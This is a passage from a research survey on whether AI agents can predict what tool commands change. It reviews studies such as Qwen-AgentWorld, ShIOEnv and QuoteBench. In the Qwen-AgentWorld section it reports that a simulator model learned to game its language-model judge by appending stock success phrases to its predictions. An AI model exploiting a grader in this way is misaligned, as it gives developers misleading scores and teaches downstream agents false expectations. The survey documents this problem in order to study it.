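Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also extends the theorem to hidden states, but it recovers a model of the observations. Like the predictor that combines effects and reports, such a model need not contain the effects themselves. The method also depends on resetting the environment to probe it repeatedly, which is possible in a test folder but not with a sent email.

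Even an agent that knew the probabilities perfectly could not tell from them what had happened in a particular case. After an error like the one for the deleted file, it would still need to read the state back.

### Learning effects as a task, or writing them down

Supporters of the explicit-model view accept that a general agent needs a world model but doubt that ordinary training supplies a good one. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) distinguishes an agent's policy, which maps states to actions, from its world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The team argues that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on the policy. It cites Richens and colleagues to show that world models are necessary, and concludes that developers should train them directly.

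To do this, the team collected more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, code projects, search engines and other environments. Given the history and the latest action, the language model predicts what the environment will return. Training on this task before other agent training is meant to teach a model to think through the consequences of a command before running it, and it raised scores on seven agent benchmarks.

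The Qwen Team also argues that an agent that can predict the response to an action should in principle do no worse than one that can't. This is true if the agent can ignore bad predictions. But an agent that is confident in a wrong prediction might skip a check it would otherwise have made.

Rare failures are a better argument for explicit prediction. An agent might complete thousands of real copies before one stopped halfway, but a model trained to imitate the environment can simulate that failure as often as developers want. The Qwen Team used its model to simulate intermittent errors and batches that partly failed. Developers still have to think of a failure before they can request it, and a developer who didn't know that S3 can return a success code with an error in the response body would be unlikely to ask for that.

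The training target is also narrower than the team's definition of a world model, which refers to the next state. The model learns to predict the next observation, because that is what the recordings contain. It may still learn a lot about hidden effects, since a file deleted in one step will be missing from a listing in a later one. But if nobody ran the listing, the recording contains no evidence of whether the file was gone. The Qwen Team found that simulated training also depended on a sufficiently detailed description of the initial state.

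The other way to make a tool model explicit is to write it down. Upreti and colleagues list seven kinds of information that an agent's world model should contain and propose a form for each that developers could store outside the language model.

| Component | What it covers | How current agents hold it | Proposed explicit form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Facts about the world | In the model's weights, partly unreliable | Knowledge graph |
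| Tool or action model | Preconditions, effects and reliability | Descriptions in ordinary language | Specification in a planning language |
| Environment dynamics | How the environment responds to actions | Whatever the tools return | State machine or learned model |
| Self-model | The agent's abilities, limits and uncertainty | Fragments, such as confidence in a single step | Registry of capabilities |
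| Other-agent model | Users, other agents and adversaries | Implicit and partial | Explicit models of each |
| Task model | What the user wants, as opposed to the literal request | Reconstructed at every call | Stored statement of the goal |
| Causal model | Causes and effects, for reasoning about alternatives | Largely absent | Causal graph |

The second row is the closest to a tool model as defined here. Upreti and colleagues have in mind PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which each action has preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. An entry for adding a column in MySQL could require that the table exists, and list as effects that the table has the new column and that any open transaction has been committed. The PostgreSQL entry would have only the first effect. Suppose an agent planned to update two rows, add a column and roll everything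 back if something looked wrong. A program could check this plan against the MySQL entry and reject it before the agent ran anything.

Upreti and colleagues propose a loop of this kind. The language model suggests an action, a symbolic program checks it against the written model, and the agent acts and then updates the written model with the result. They argue that current agents are bad at this update and may reinterpret a tool's output to fit what they already believed. A program that stores each belief separately can withdraw the ones that new evidence contradicts.

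This approach makes mistakes easier to find, but somebody still has to write the entries and keep them correct. For example, an entry copied from the published specification for removing a file from a network drive would repeat the specification's mistake about what a failed reply means. Basic PDDL also gives every action definite effects and can't represent a lost reply, although researchers have developed extensions for uncertain effects and limited observation. Upreti and colleagues predict that agents with explicit models will score higher on their measures of agent behaviour, but they haven't tested this, and they concede that a purely neural agent could in principle do as well.

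### Guarantees in the tool and the runtime

Better predictions and better documentation don't help if the agent has no way to get the missing fact. Li proves this for requests that may arrive late at a service that doesn't accept idempotency keys. Suppose an agent sends a charge, gets a timeout, and always completes the task within ten minutes if the request was lost. To do that, it must send the charge again within those ten minutes. Now suppose the request is instead stuck in a queue and goes through after 13 minutes. For the first ten minutes, every query returns the same answer as if the request had been lost, so the agent still sends the second charge and the customer pays twice.

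The proof depends only on what the agent can observe, not on how intelligent it is. Waiting longer helps if there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect, but Li notes that few services publish one. The agent can also ask a person or report the outcome as uncertain, which avoids the duplicate but leaves the task unfinished for now.

An idempotency key solves the problem at the service, because the agent can repeat the request with the same key until it gets an answer. When the delayed original arrives, it has no further effect. This works only while the service stores the key. Liu and colleagues point out that the guarantee from Stripe, a payment company, depends on how long it keeps keys and on whether the repeated request has the same details.

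Li, the main proponent of the contract view, tested it by varying the model, the harness and the contract in the same simulated office. The contract mattered most when a read-back could not show what had happened; otherwise, the choice of model mattered most. Liu and colleagues likewise hold that only an idempotent receiving service can prevent duplicate effects. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) puts the guarantee in a transactional runtime, which records an identifier in the same transaction as the effect so that the agent can look up the outcome if the reply is lost.

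A contract can ensure that an action happens exactly once, but not that it is the right action. An idempotency key prevents a second charge to the wrong customer but not the first charge, and a transaction that works as specified can still delete the wrong table. Developers also can't easily change the contract of a tool they don't own. And the agent still has to use the contract properly, which GPT-5.6 Luna failed to do when it retried with an invalid key.

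### Where the views are compatible

Few people seem to hold any of these views in a pure form. Richens and colleagues provide the best argument for the competence view, but they argue that if agents have to learn a world model anyway, this is a reason to build systems that learn one explicitly rather than leave it to emerge unaided. They also warn that their theorem doesn't establish what an agent must learn about hidden states. So none of them clearly defends the claim that better models alone will solve every problem with tools.

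No one defends a pure version of the explicit-model view either, given the concession by Upreti and colleagues. Sanjana Gopnal Swamy may come closest to a pure contract view, arguing, in Li's summary, that whether an action happens exactly once depends on the system that carries it out, not on the prompt. That argument rests on scripted agents and concerns only duplicate actions. Li takes a mixed position, leaving recoverable failures to the model and the rest to the contract.

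A written contract can also serve as an explicit tool model. In Li's simulated office, each tool has a machine-readable record of whether it is idempotent or destructive, how to read back its effects, how long reads may lag and which action compensates for it. Only the harness had access to this record, but a developer could give the same information to a language model or a planning program. In this case, the explicit-model and contract views differ mainly in which component has to act on the information.

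### Where the views part

The views lead to different expectations on six questions, and for each one there is evidence that could favour one view over another.

The most direct test of the competence view is to have agents predict both what a command will change and what it will report. If agents that perform well also predict accurately without special training, even for rare failures, they acquired their model of the tools by becoming competent. If strong agents predict badly, and practice at prediction improves their actions more than the same amount of ordinary training, the explicit-model view gains support.

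The theorem gives little reason to expect that an agent's knowledge will transfer between environments. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because adapting can depend on knowing which of two linked changes causes the other. An agent also has to recognise that the environment is different. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) trained small agents in a maze where the up and down controls were sometimes swapped without notice. When an agent first reached the junction, its internal state held no usable information about which version of the maze it was in. After an agent with a memory had tried one branch and returned, a simple classifier could identify the version from its internal state with at least 97% accuracy.

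An agent can safely explore a maze by trying its branches, but it risks damaging live data if it tries a schema change to find out whether MySQL can roll it back. A useful test would give an agent the same task in PostgreSQL and MySQL without naming the database. An agent that checks the version and adjusts its plan would support the competence view, while one that behaves correctly only after receiving the written rule would support the explicit-model view.

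Varying the model and the contract separately would test these views for hidden outcomes. The contract view predicts that stronger models will still cause duplicates when requests arrive late, unless they wait long enough or leave the task unfinished. It also predicts that the duplicates will mostly disappear once the service accepts keys. If stronger models also removed most of the duplicates in services without keys, with an acceptable amount of waiting or asking for help, the competence view would be more plausible than Li's proof alone suggests.

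Whether an action can be undone may depend on a setting or a backup that doesn't appear in the command. It would be evidence for the competence view if agents checked whether an S3 bucket keeps old versions and made a copy if it doesn't. If they do this only when the tool's description labels deletion as permanent, the explicit-model view explains their behavior better. If they can't find out whether a usable backup exists, or proceed knowing there is none, the best protection is a tool that keeps deleted data by default.

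The causes of real data losses are harder to establish because incident logs rarely record what the agent expected, so it would help to record its prediction before each destructive command. If agents mostly expected something harmless, better knowledge of the tool would have prevented many of the losses, whether that knowledge came from a more capable AI model or an explicit model of the tool. Limits on what the runtime allows would have been more useful if agents mostly predicted the loss correctly and went ahead, because teaching them more about the tool would have done little.

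Researchers can use the remedies to decide between the views only if they compare them on the same tasks. A suitable experiment would give agents a stronger model, training in prediction, written rules or a safer tool contract, separately and in combination, and grade them with final-state checks that also count duplicates. If a stronger model made the other remedies redundant, the competence view would be right for those tasks. If prediction training or written rules still reduced the damage under a safe contract, the explicit-model view would be right about a gap that the contract doesn't close. If only a safer contract reduced the damage, regardless of the model's knowledge, the guarantees would belong in the tool.

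## Whether language models can predict what a command will do

Language models can often predict the error that a faulty terminal command will return, but they are less reliable at tracking what earlier commands changed. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a model predicts the next screen of output. A model could do well on such a test and still explain the rule behind the output badly, or fail to use its own prediction when it acts.

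### Four ways to test a tool model

The simplest test is to ask the model how a command behaves, for example whether `mv` is atomic. A wrong answer shows a gap in what the model can state, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model would apply the rule in practice, because it may be repeating a sentence from a manual.

In a prediction test, the experimenter describes a particular situation and asks the model what will happen, so the model has to apply the rule. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about code, does this with ordinary Python programs. A tracing tool records the value of every variable as a program runs, and the model answers roughly four questions per program about these intermediate values. For an agent's tool, the experimenter can ask for the output, the resulting state or both. The output is easier to grade because it is already in a log, while grading the state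 requires inspecting the system. A model may know the rule and still predict wrongly because it makes an arithmetic mistake or lacks a fact about the starting state. The question may also prompt the model to consider a risk that it would have overlooked while working.

Watching an agent at work avoids that last problem, but different beliefs can lead to the same action. An agent that copies a folder before deleting it may expect the deletion to be permanent, or it may copy every folder it deletes, whatever it expects.

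Finally, researchers can read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to extract one fact from the activations. A probe could in principle detect an expectation that doesn't show in the model's answers or actions, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading commercial models.

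### What activations reveal

Most research on model activations and tool use examines whether a model will call a tool, not what the call will change. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) isolates an internal signal that controls this decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) finds that activations indicate when a model needs a tool, even if it fails to call one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) applies probes just before each action to detect missed and unnecessary calls.

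Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied something closer to tool state in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. They recorded the activations of two medium-sized open models during 22,714 attempts at software tasks and ran the project's tests on every version of the code the agents produced. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether the current version passed. Given one passing and one failing case, the best probe scored the passing one higher 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing, and no task appeared in both the training and test data.

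The probes also predicted, better than chance, whether the code would pass up to about 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents anticipate their future edits. But the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the code often stayed the same for many steps. The probes may partly have been detecting the current state of the code, or that the task was easy.

*CodeRL+* (2025) describes a more direct measure of program state, in which probes estimate the final values of numerical variables in code the model has written. These studies include no comparable measure of a tool's effects, such as whether a half-finished upload has left anything behind.

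A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied a task in which a model reads a list of names with a job for each, then some filler, and has to recall one of the jobs. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, a probe identified the right job in 73% of the trials that the model got wrong. In Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. This shows that the activations at that point can influence the answer, but not that the model normally relies on the same information, or where its own computation went wrong. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) similarly reports that, in code tasks, an external probe may recover an answer that the rest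 of the model cannot.

A probe also can't distinguish a lost request from a lost reply when both produce the same timeout message. It could at most detect whether the model represents both possibilities.

### One question for four systems

The interrupted report is a good test of prediction. The program stops after successfully writing the second of April's three figures (120, 90 and 30), and the question is which three numbers a reader will then find. There are two versions of the question for each system.

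| System | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | The program moves each new file over the old one | It puts the new files in a separate folder and switches a link at the end |
| Amazon S3 | It uploads each new file over the old one | It uploads under a new prefix and changes a pointer object at the end |
| Git | It edits three files, and the reader opens the working tree | It makes the same edits and commits at the end, and the reader opens the last commit |
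| PostgreSQL | It sends three separate updates | It sends three updates in one transaction |

The reader gets the mixture (120, 90 and 40) in every unprotected version and March's figures (100, 60 and 40) in every protected one, so a model can't infer the answer from the system's name alone. A model that had learned only that databases are safe and shells are risky would get half the shell and database questions wrong. The prompt has to specify default settings, a single file system and no other writers, because otherwise the test would partly measure the model's guesses about the setup.

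In all eight versions, the last completed step succeeded, so the experimenter should ask about the program's success messages and the reader's figures separately.

The same item can test actions if an agent receives the system after the crash and has to finish the job. An agent that believes the first two updates survived in the transaction version would update only the profit, leaving 100, 60 and 30. An agent that set all three rows again would get the right result in both PostgreSQL versions, whatever it believed about the crash.

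It is better to ask for probabilities than for a single answer. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, then measures how far the forecast was from what happened:

B = Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

*pᵢ* is the forecast probability of outcome *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible is 2. Suppose the possible answers are the March report, the mixture and the April report, and the mixture is correct.

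| Forecast (March, mixture, April) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong: 95%, 4%, 1% | 0.95² + (0.04 − 1)² + 0.01² = 0.9025 + 0.9216 + 0.0001 | 1.8242 |
| Hedged: 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.50² + (0.45 − 1)² + 0.05² = 0.2500 + 0.3025 + 0.0025 | 0.5550 |
| Confident and right: 4%, 95%, 1% | 0.04² + (0.95 − 1)² + 0.01² = 0.0016 + 0.0025 + 0.0001 | 0.0042 |

The first two forecasts both favour March, so a test that counted only the top answer would treat them alike. But an agent with the second forecast has good reason to check the report before continuing, while an agent with the first has little. Over all eight versions, a model that was always 95% confident and right half the time would average about 0.91. A model that always gave March and the mixture 50% each would average 0.50 without knowing anything about the systems.

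Sometimes a hedged forecast is the best one available. In the earlier example of the deleted file, there was a 40% chance after the error that the file was gone. Forecasting 40% gives an average Brier score of 0.48, which is better than the 0.80 from being certain that the file is still there. No forecast does better than 0.48 on average without another look at the folder.

### How Qwen-AgentWorld learns to predict

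No published results exist for this item, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* tests prediction on a much larger scale. Its models cover seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software projects and tools connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside services). In each, the model learns to predict the next observation:

*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*, *o*₀ … *o*ₜ, *a*₀ … *a*ₜ)

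The prompt *c* describes the environment and often its starting state. The *o*'s are the observations so far, and the *a*'s are the agent's actions, including the latest one. The Qwen Team trained models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters in three stages.

The first stage, continual pre-training, extends a language model's ordinary training with recorded interactions and texts on subjects such as cybersecurity, law and medicine. The model learns to predict each recorded response word by word, without reasoning first. Some responses only repeat the request, so the training ignores 95% of the text in those turns.

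In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reason about a command before predicting its result. A general-purpose model wrote three predictions, each with reasoning, for each of 10,250 interactions. A judge chose the best prediction for each interaction, and the team kept the 7,094 that scored high enough.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes predictions and receives a score for each. This stage used 92,308 examples, about 34,000 of them from terminals. A language model judge supplied 90% of the reward, and programs that checked particular facts supplied the rest. The model learned to exploit the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predicted output. An agent that trusted such a simulator would learn to expect success messages that the real tool never sends. The fact-checking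 programs were one of the team's defences against this exploit.

The team also cleaned the data in ways that affect what a model learns about rare failures. It skipped cycles in which an agent repeatedly got an error and retried. For graphical environments, it dropped runs with web errors and turns in which nothing visibly changed, usually because the system or network was slow. This filtering helps a model learn how actions normally work, but an agent most needs an accurate tool model when it faces delays and retries.

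### How AgentWorldBench scores predictions

The Qwen Team built AgentWorldBench from runs of five strong agents on nine existing benchmarks. The agents acted in real environments, so the true response to every action is known. For text environments, the team took the first turn, the last turn and three random turns from each run. It then kept a random half of the samples from all environments. The final benchmark has 2,170 samples.

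GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real response and rates the prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism and completeness. A model's score is the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100, not the percentage of commands it predicted correctly. The two other language models that the team tried as judges were more lenient but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

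| Model | Terminal | Software engineering | MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 46.1 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| The same size after prediction training | 54.0 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 55.3 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| The same size after prediction training | 57.7 | 68.5 | 68.2 |

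Prediction training helped the smaller model a lot, especially in software engineering, where it gained 18 points. The larger model gained 2.4 points on terminals, 4.1 in software engineering and nothing on MCP tools. This fits the competence view fairly well, since the larger model could already predict almost as well without the training. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15 points below its predecessor on MCP tools.

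*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.8 on terminals and 65.9 in software engineering, close to the older models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 60.7 on terminals, slightly above every model in the Qwen Team's comparison.

### A plausible screen and a correct state

A model can score well without knowing what is on the machine. If a terminal command lists a folder that existed before the session began, the judge's instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* require only a plausible listing in the right format. This is fair to a simulator that has never had access to the folder, but an agent about to delete the folder needs to know what it contains. The judge is stricter about anything the session determines, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written.

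Successful deletions are harder to judge from output, because `rm` normally prints nothing when it works. A model can correctly predict the empty output and still be wrong about whether the file exists.

The Qwen Team tested this kind of memory separately, using programs that check specific facts. On terminals, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 89% of errors, such as the one for deleting a file that doesn't exist, but stayed consistent with earlier changes in only 54% of cases. Its consistency on MCP tools was 88%, so the gap is not universal. Prediction training raised the larger Qwen model's consistency from 43% to 51% on terminals and from 32% to 57% in software engineering. The test used only errors that follow with certainty from the situation, so it doesn't show how well models predict lost replies or copies that stop halfway.

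During reinforcement learning, the smaller model's formatting reached 90% of its eventual improvement within 90 training steps, while its consistency took about 250. Factual accuracy stayed the lowest of the five ratings throughout. A model's predictions can therefore look like real terminal output well before their contents are reliable.

Ragsdale and Boppana (2025), in *ShIOEnv*, directly measured the hidden changes that shell commands make. Their system runs a command in a virtual machine and records the printed output, the exit code and changes to the system, including its files, permissions and environment variables. They built it to help train simulated shells for decoy computers that attract hackers, and tested models on 357 commands from the logs of such decoys.

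Predicted output was scored by how much editing it would need to match the real output. For state changes, the score was the number of changes in both the predicted and real lists, divided by the number in at least one of them. If a command creates a folder and deletes a file, a model that predicts only the new folder scores 1/2.

| Predictor | Output similarity | Overlap in state changes |
|---|---|---|
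| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| CodeT5, trained on commands with random arguments | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| CodeT5, trained on commands with valid arguments | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The two GPT models predicted output about equally well, but one was far better at predicting what the commands changed. When Ragsdale and Boppana gave CodeT5, a small model for code, five times as many training examples with valid arguments, its output similarity rose from 0.66 to 0.74 but its state-change score stayed at 0.58. These results are good evidence that output alone is a poor measure of how well a model predicts what a command will do. They are weak evidence about the best current agents, because the general models tested were small and are now old. Every command also started from the same saved machine state and ran without interruption.

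Long and colleagues found that errors about state can accumulate over a long task. They had an agent play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in a simulation run by a language model. The agent completed 97% of its tasks in the simulation, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game. In one case, the agent used a `put` command that the game doesn't support. The simulator accepted the command and described the object as moved, and its later responses were all consistent with that mistake.

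Long and colleagues' own system, Trace2Env, keeps an explicit record of the current state and predicts both the output and the lasting changes for each action. It also consults a reference book compiled from recordings of the real environment. The agent's success in the simulation fell to 88%, but 85% of the tasks now succeeded on replay, close to the 93% it achieved when playing the real game directly. In SciWorld, a game about science experiments, success on replay rose from 45% to 60%. They did not run replays in a shell or a database.

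Trace2Env raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on AgentWorldBench's terminal tasks from 55.8 to 65.4. This supports the explicit-model view, though most of the gain came without written rules. With only a description of the possible actions and the facts to keep track of, the system scored 62.1. Adding recorded examples raised the score by about 2.5 points, while adding general rules and notes without the examples made no clear difference.

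### Whether better predictions lead to better actions

To measure how prediction training affects an agent, the Qwen Team applied reinforcement learning on prediction alone to a 35-billion-parameter model, then tested it as an agent without further training.

| Agent benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 | 3.4 |
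| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 | 5.2 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 | 12.8 |
| Claw-Eval (general assistant tasks) | 53.6 | 64.9 | 11.3 |
| QwenClawBench (general assistant tasks) | 39.8 | 49.4 | 9.7 |
| BFCL v4 (tool calls) | 62.3 | 71.3 | 9.0 |

Gains this broad are impressive for a model that practised only single predictions and made no tool calls during that training. On Terminal-Bench turns where the model had written down what it expected to happen, the proportion of correct expectations rose from 70% to 78%. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the address. Before the training, the model expected the server to look up where to deliver a message before checking whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time. The trained model knew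 that the server checked the recipient first, so it added the address to the right list.

This is evidence that prediction training improves both forecasts and actions, but it does not yet show that prediction training is better than other training, because no model in the comparison received the same amount of ordinary agent training. Part of the gain could come from extra practice at reasoning. The 78% covers only the turns in which the model chose to write a prediction. The Qwen Team cites a more direct comparison by Shrivastava and colleagues, in which adding output prediction to ordinary agent training roughly doubled the pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

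Good predictions help an agent only if it knows how to use them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can process images try actions in a simulator before taking them. The agent tasks were two puzzle games, navigation through rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the current environment, so its predictions were accurate.

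Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When the models had to simulate each action before taking it, average performance dropped further. Agents often planned the same step repeatedly or misread what the simulator returned. They also failed more often on tasks where they called the simulator more, although this may partly be because they made more calls when a task was hard.

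These models are older than the best current agents, and none of the tasks involved a shell or a database. But some command-line tools have accurate previews too, such as the list of files from `git clean -n`. Qian and colleagues' results are a reason to test whether agents run such a preview without being told to, and whether they change their plan when it lists an important file.

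## Whether correct knowledge carries over from one environment to another

An agent can write a command that would be right in one environment but is wrong in the one where the command runs. The agent may not know the relevant rule, or may know it but not realise that it applies. To separate these causes, an experimenter can tell the agent about the environment without explaining the rule. If the agent then gets the command right, it already knew the rule and lacked only the information about the environment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, ran this experiment on Bash, the usual shell on Linux.

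### One command read by two shells

QuoteBench has 56 tasks in 14 families, such as writing exact text to a file, handling awkward filenames, producing JSON and making Git commits. Each family has one plain version and three versions with characters that have a special meaning in the shell, such as quotation marks, dollar signs and backticks. The model gets one attempt to write a single Bash command. A program then checks the final state, such as the exact bytes of a file, so any command that produces the right result passes. To test the checks, Li and colleagues corrupted correct results in 197 ways, and the checks rejected every corrupted result.

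Suppose the task is to save a short sentence that has backticks around the word "date". Bash runs whatever is between backticks as a command and inserts the output, and the command `date` prints the current date and time. Single quotes turn this off, so a model might write:

```
echo 'Run `date` now' > note.txt
```

Run directly, this saves the right sentence. But software that sends commands to another machine or into a container often puts the whole command inside double quotes and passes it to a second shell:

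```
bash -c "echo 'Run `date` now' > note.txt"
```

The outer shell processes this line before the inner one starts. Inside double quotes, single quotes are ordinary characters and don't protect the backticks, so the outer shell runs `date` and inserts the result. The file then contains something like "Run Sat Dec 5 09:00:00 UTC 2026 now", and the exit code is zero.

A backslash before each backtick would fix this, because the outer shell removes the backslashes and leaves the backticks alone. But if that version ran directly, the backslashes would end up in the file. The model therefore needs to know whether its command will pass through an outer shell, unless it uses a form that works in both cases, such as `printf` with the numeric code for a backtick.

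Li and colleagues first told each model that its command would run directly, then ran the reply both directly and through a second shell. They then asked again, replacing that statement with a description of the outer command and its double quotes, without any advice about quoting. They ran the new replies both ways too.

| Model | Told "direct", run directly | Told "direct", run through two shells | Told of two shells, run through two | Told of two shells, run directly |
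|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 30.4% | 89.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | 80.4% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 80.4% |

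GPT-5.6 Sol passed 53 of the 56 tasks when its commands ran directly, but only 17 when the same commands went through a second shell. Since the commands were unchanged, the extra shell caused the whole drop. When the prompt described the second shell, the model wrote new commands that passed 51 tasks. The model was compensating for a very large effect, which would not show up in a benchmark that compared only the first and last pass rates (94.6% and 91.1%).

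The extra shell lowered every model's score by 55.4 to 73.2 points. Even on the plain tasks, scores fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models also use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands.

### A missing fact or a missing rule

GPT-5.6 Sol's recovery shows that it already knew how to quote for a second shell. Its earlier failures don't show that it misunderstood the tool, because the prompt had told it that the command would run directly. Six of the eight models recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points in this way.

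Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recovered nothing, so the missing fact can't have been their only problem. They may not have known the quoting rule, or may have known it but failed to apply it. Li and colleagues tested this by adding advice on escaping special characters to the description of the second shell. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 32 tasks to 46, which suggests that it had lacked the rule or needed a reminder. Qwen3.5-27B and Flash-Lite each gained only one task, so they apparently had trouble applying the rule even when given both the fact and the advice. The advice made no consistent difference to the three strongest models.

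A model could also have passed by memorising one fix for nested shells. To test this, Li and colleagues described the outer command as using single quotes in some prompts and double quotes in others, then ran each reply through both versions. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies written for single quotes, 53 worked with single quotes and only 10 with double quotes, so the model was adapting to the description. The pattern also held on 42 unpublished tasks, where its score fell from 92.9% to 19.0% with the extra shell and rose to 97.6% when the prompt mentioned that shell.

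More reasoning helped models use their knowledge of the second shell but did not make up for lacking it. With that knowledge, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% at its lowest reasoning setting and 94.6% at its highest. Without it, its score through two shells was 28.6% at the lowest setting and 30.4% at the highest.

### Real remote commands, other systems and exit codes

The second shell in these tests was added artificially, but real remote commands have the same effect. Li and colleagues sent the models' original commands through SSH, the standard program for running commands on another machine. Seven of the eight models scored the same as they had with the artificial second shell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score differed by one task. When the software that built the outer command escaped each reply properly, every result matched direct execution, so a harness can both cause and prevent this fault.

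Harnesses vary in how they run commands. In the versions that Li and colleagues inspected, Codex passed the model's command to a shell, OpenHands split it into words and started the program without a shell, and AutoGen wrote the generated code to a temporary file. An agent that moves between them may be unable to tell from the tool's description how its command will be run. It could find out by running a harmless test command, or notice a mistake afterwards by reading back the file it wrote. QuoteBench allows only one attempt, so it doesn't measure whether agents would do either.

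The same command can also behave differently on Linux and on a Mac, because Linux usually has the GNU versions of common tools and macOS has the BSD versions. For example, `sed -i` edits a file in place on Linux, but on a Mac it first requires a suffix for a backup copy. When Li and colleagues ran the commands from the main experiment on both systems, the scores differed by at most 3.6 points for six models and by 7.1 to 12.5 points for the other two.

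In an earlier set of runs, models wrote their commands on a Mac, and the researchers replayed them unchanged on Linux. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for direct commands rose from 92.9% to 100%, while Claude Fable 5's fell from 96.4% to 91.1%. The replay tested how portable the commands were, but not whether the models would have written different ones if they had known the target was Linux.

In a further experiment with six models and no added shell, about 3% to 5% of commands failed. Depending on the setup, 23.4% to 47.0% of those failures returned a success exit code even though the result was wrong.

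### Everyday terminal work

Most comparisons between environments change many things at once. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *TerminalWorld* from developers' shared recordings of their own terminal sessions. They started with 80,870 recordings, produced 1,530 tasks and checked 200 of them by hand. Eight models passed between 49.0% and 62.5% of those 200. The same models had scored between 57.0% and 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks experts wrote specifically for the benchmark.

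Across eight models, scores on Terminal-Bench and TerminalWorld had a correlation of only 0.20. For example, GPT-5.5 scored close to 83% on Terminal-Bench and 53.5% on TerminalWorld, while Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 66.7% and 57.5%. This is some evidence that skill on one collection of terminal tasks doesn't carry over well to another. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

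Even a precise correlation would not show whether the agents had wrong beliefs about how their tools behave. The benchmarks also differ in their programs, their difficulty and the planning they require. In 55.3% of failed runs, the agent never used a specialised program that appeared in the reference solution. One agent spent 56 steps building a DjVu file (a scanned-document format) byte by byte, although two programs for making such files were already installed. It may not have known these programs existed, or it may have known and not looked for them, but neither would mean it had a wrong belief about what they do.

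Chu and colleagues also removed recordings that contained destructive commands or couldn't be reproduced reliably. That makes sense for a benchmark, but it leaves out many of the situations where misunderstanding a tool does the most damage.

### The same question in different databases

SQL, the language that most relational databases use, has many dialects. To get the year from a date, for example, SQLite uses `strftime('%Y', date_col)` and MySQL uses `YEAR(date_col)`. *UniQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides correct queries in 16 dialects for each of 1,534 questions about the contents of databases. Its prompts told the models which dialect to use.

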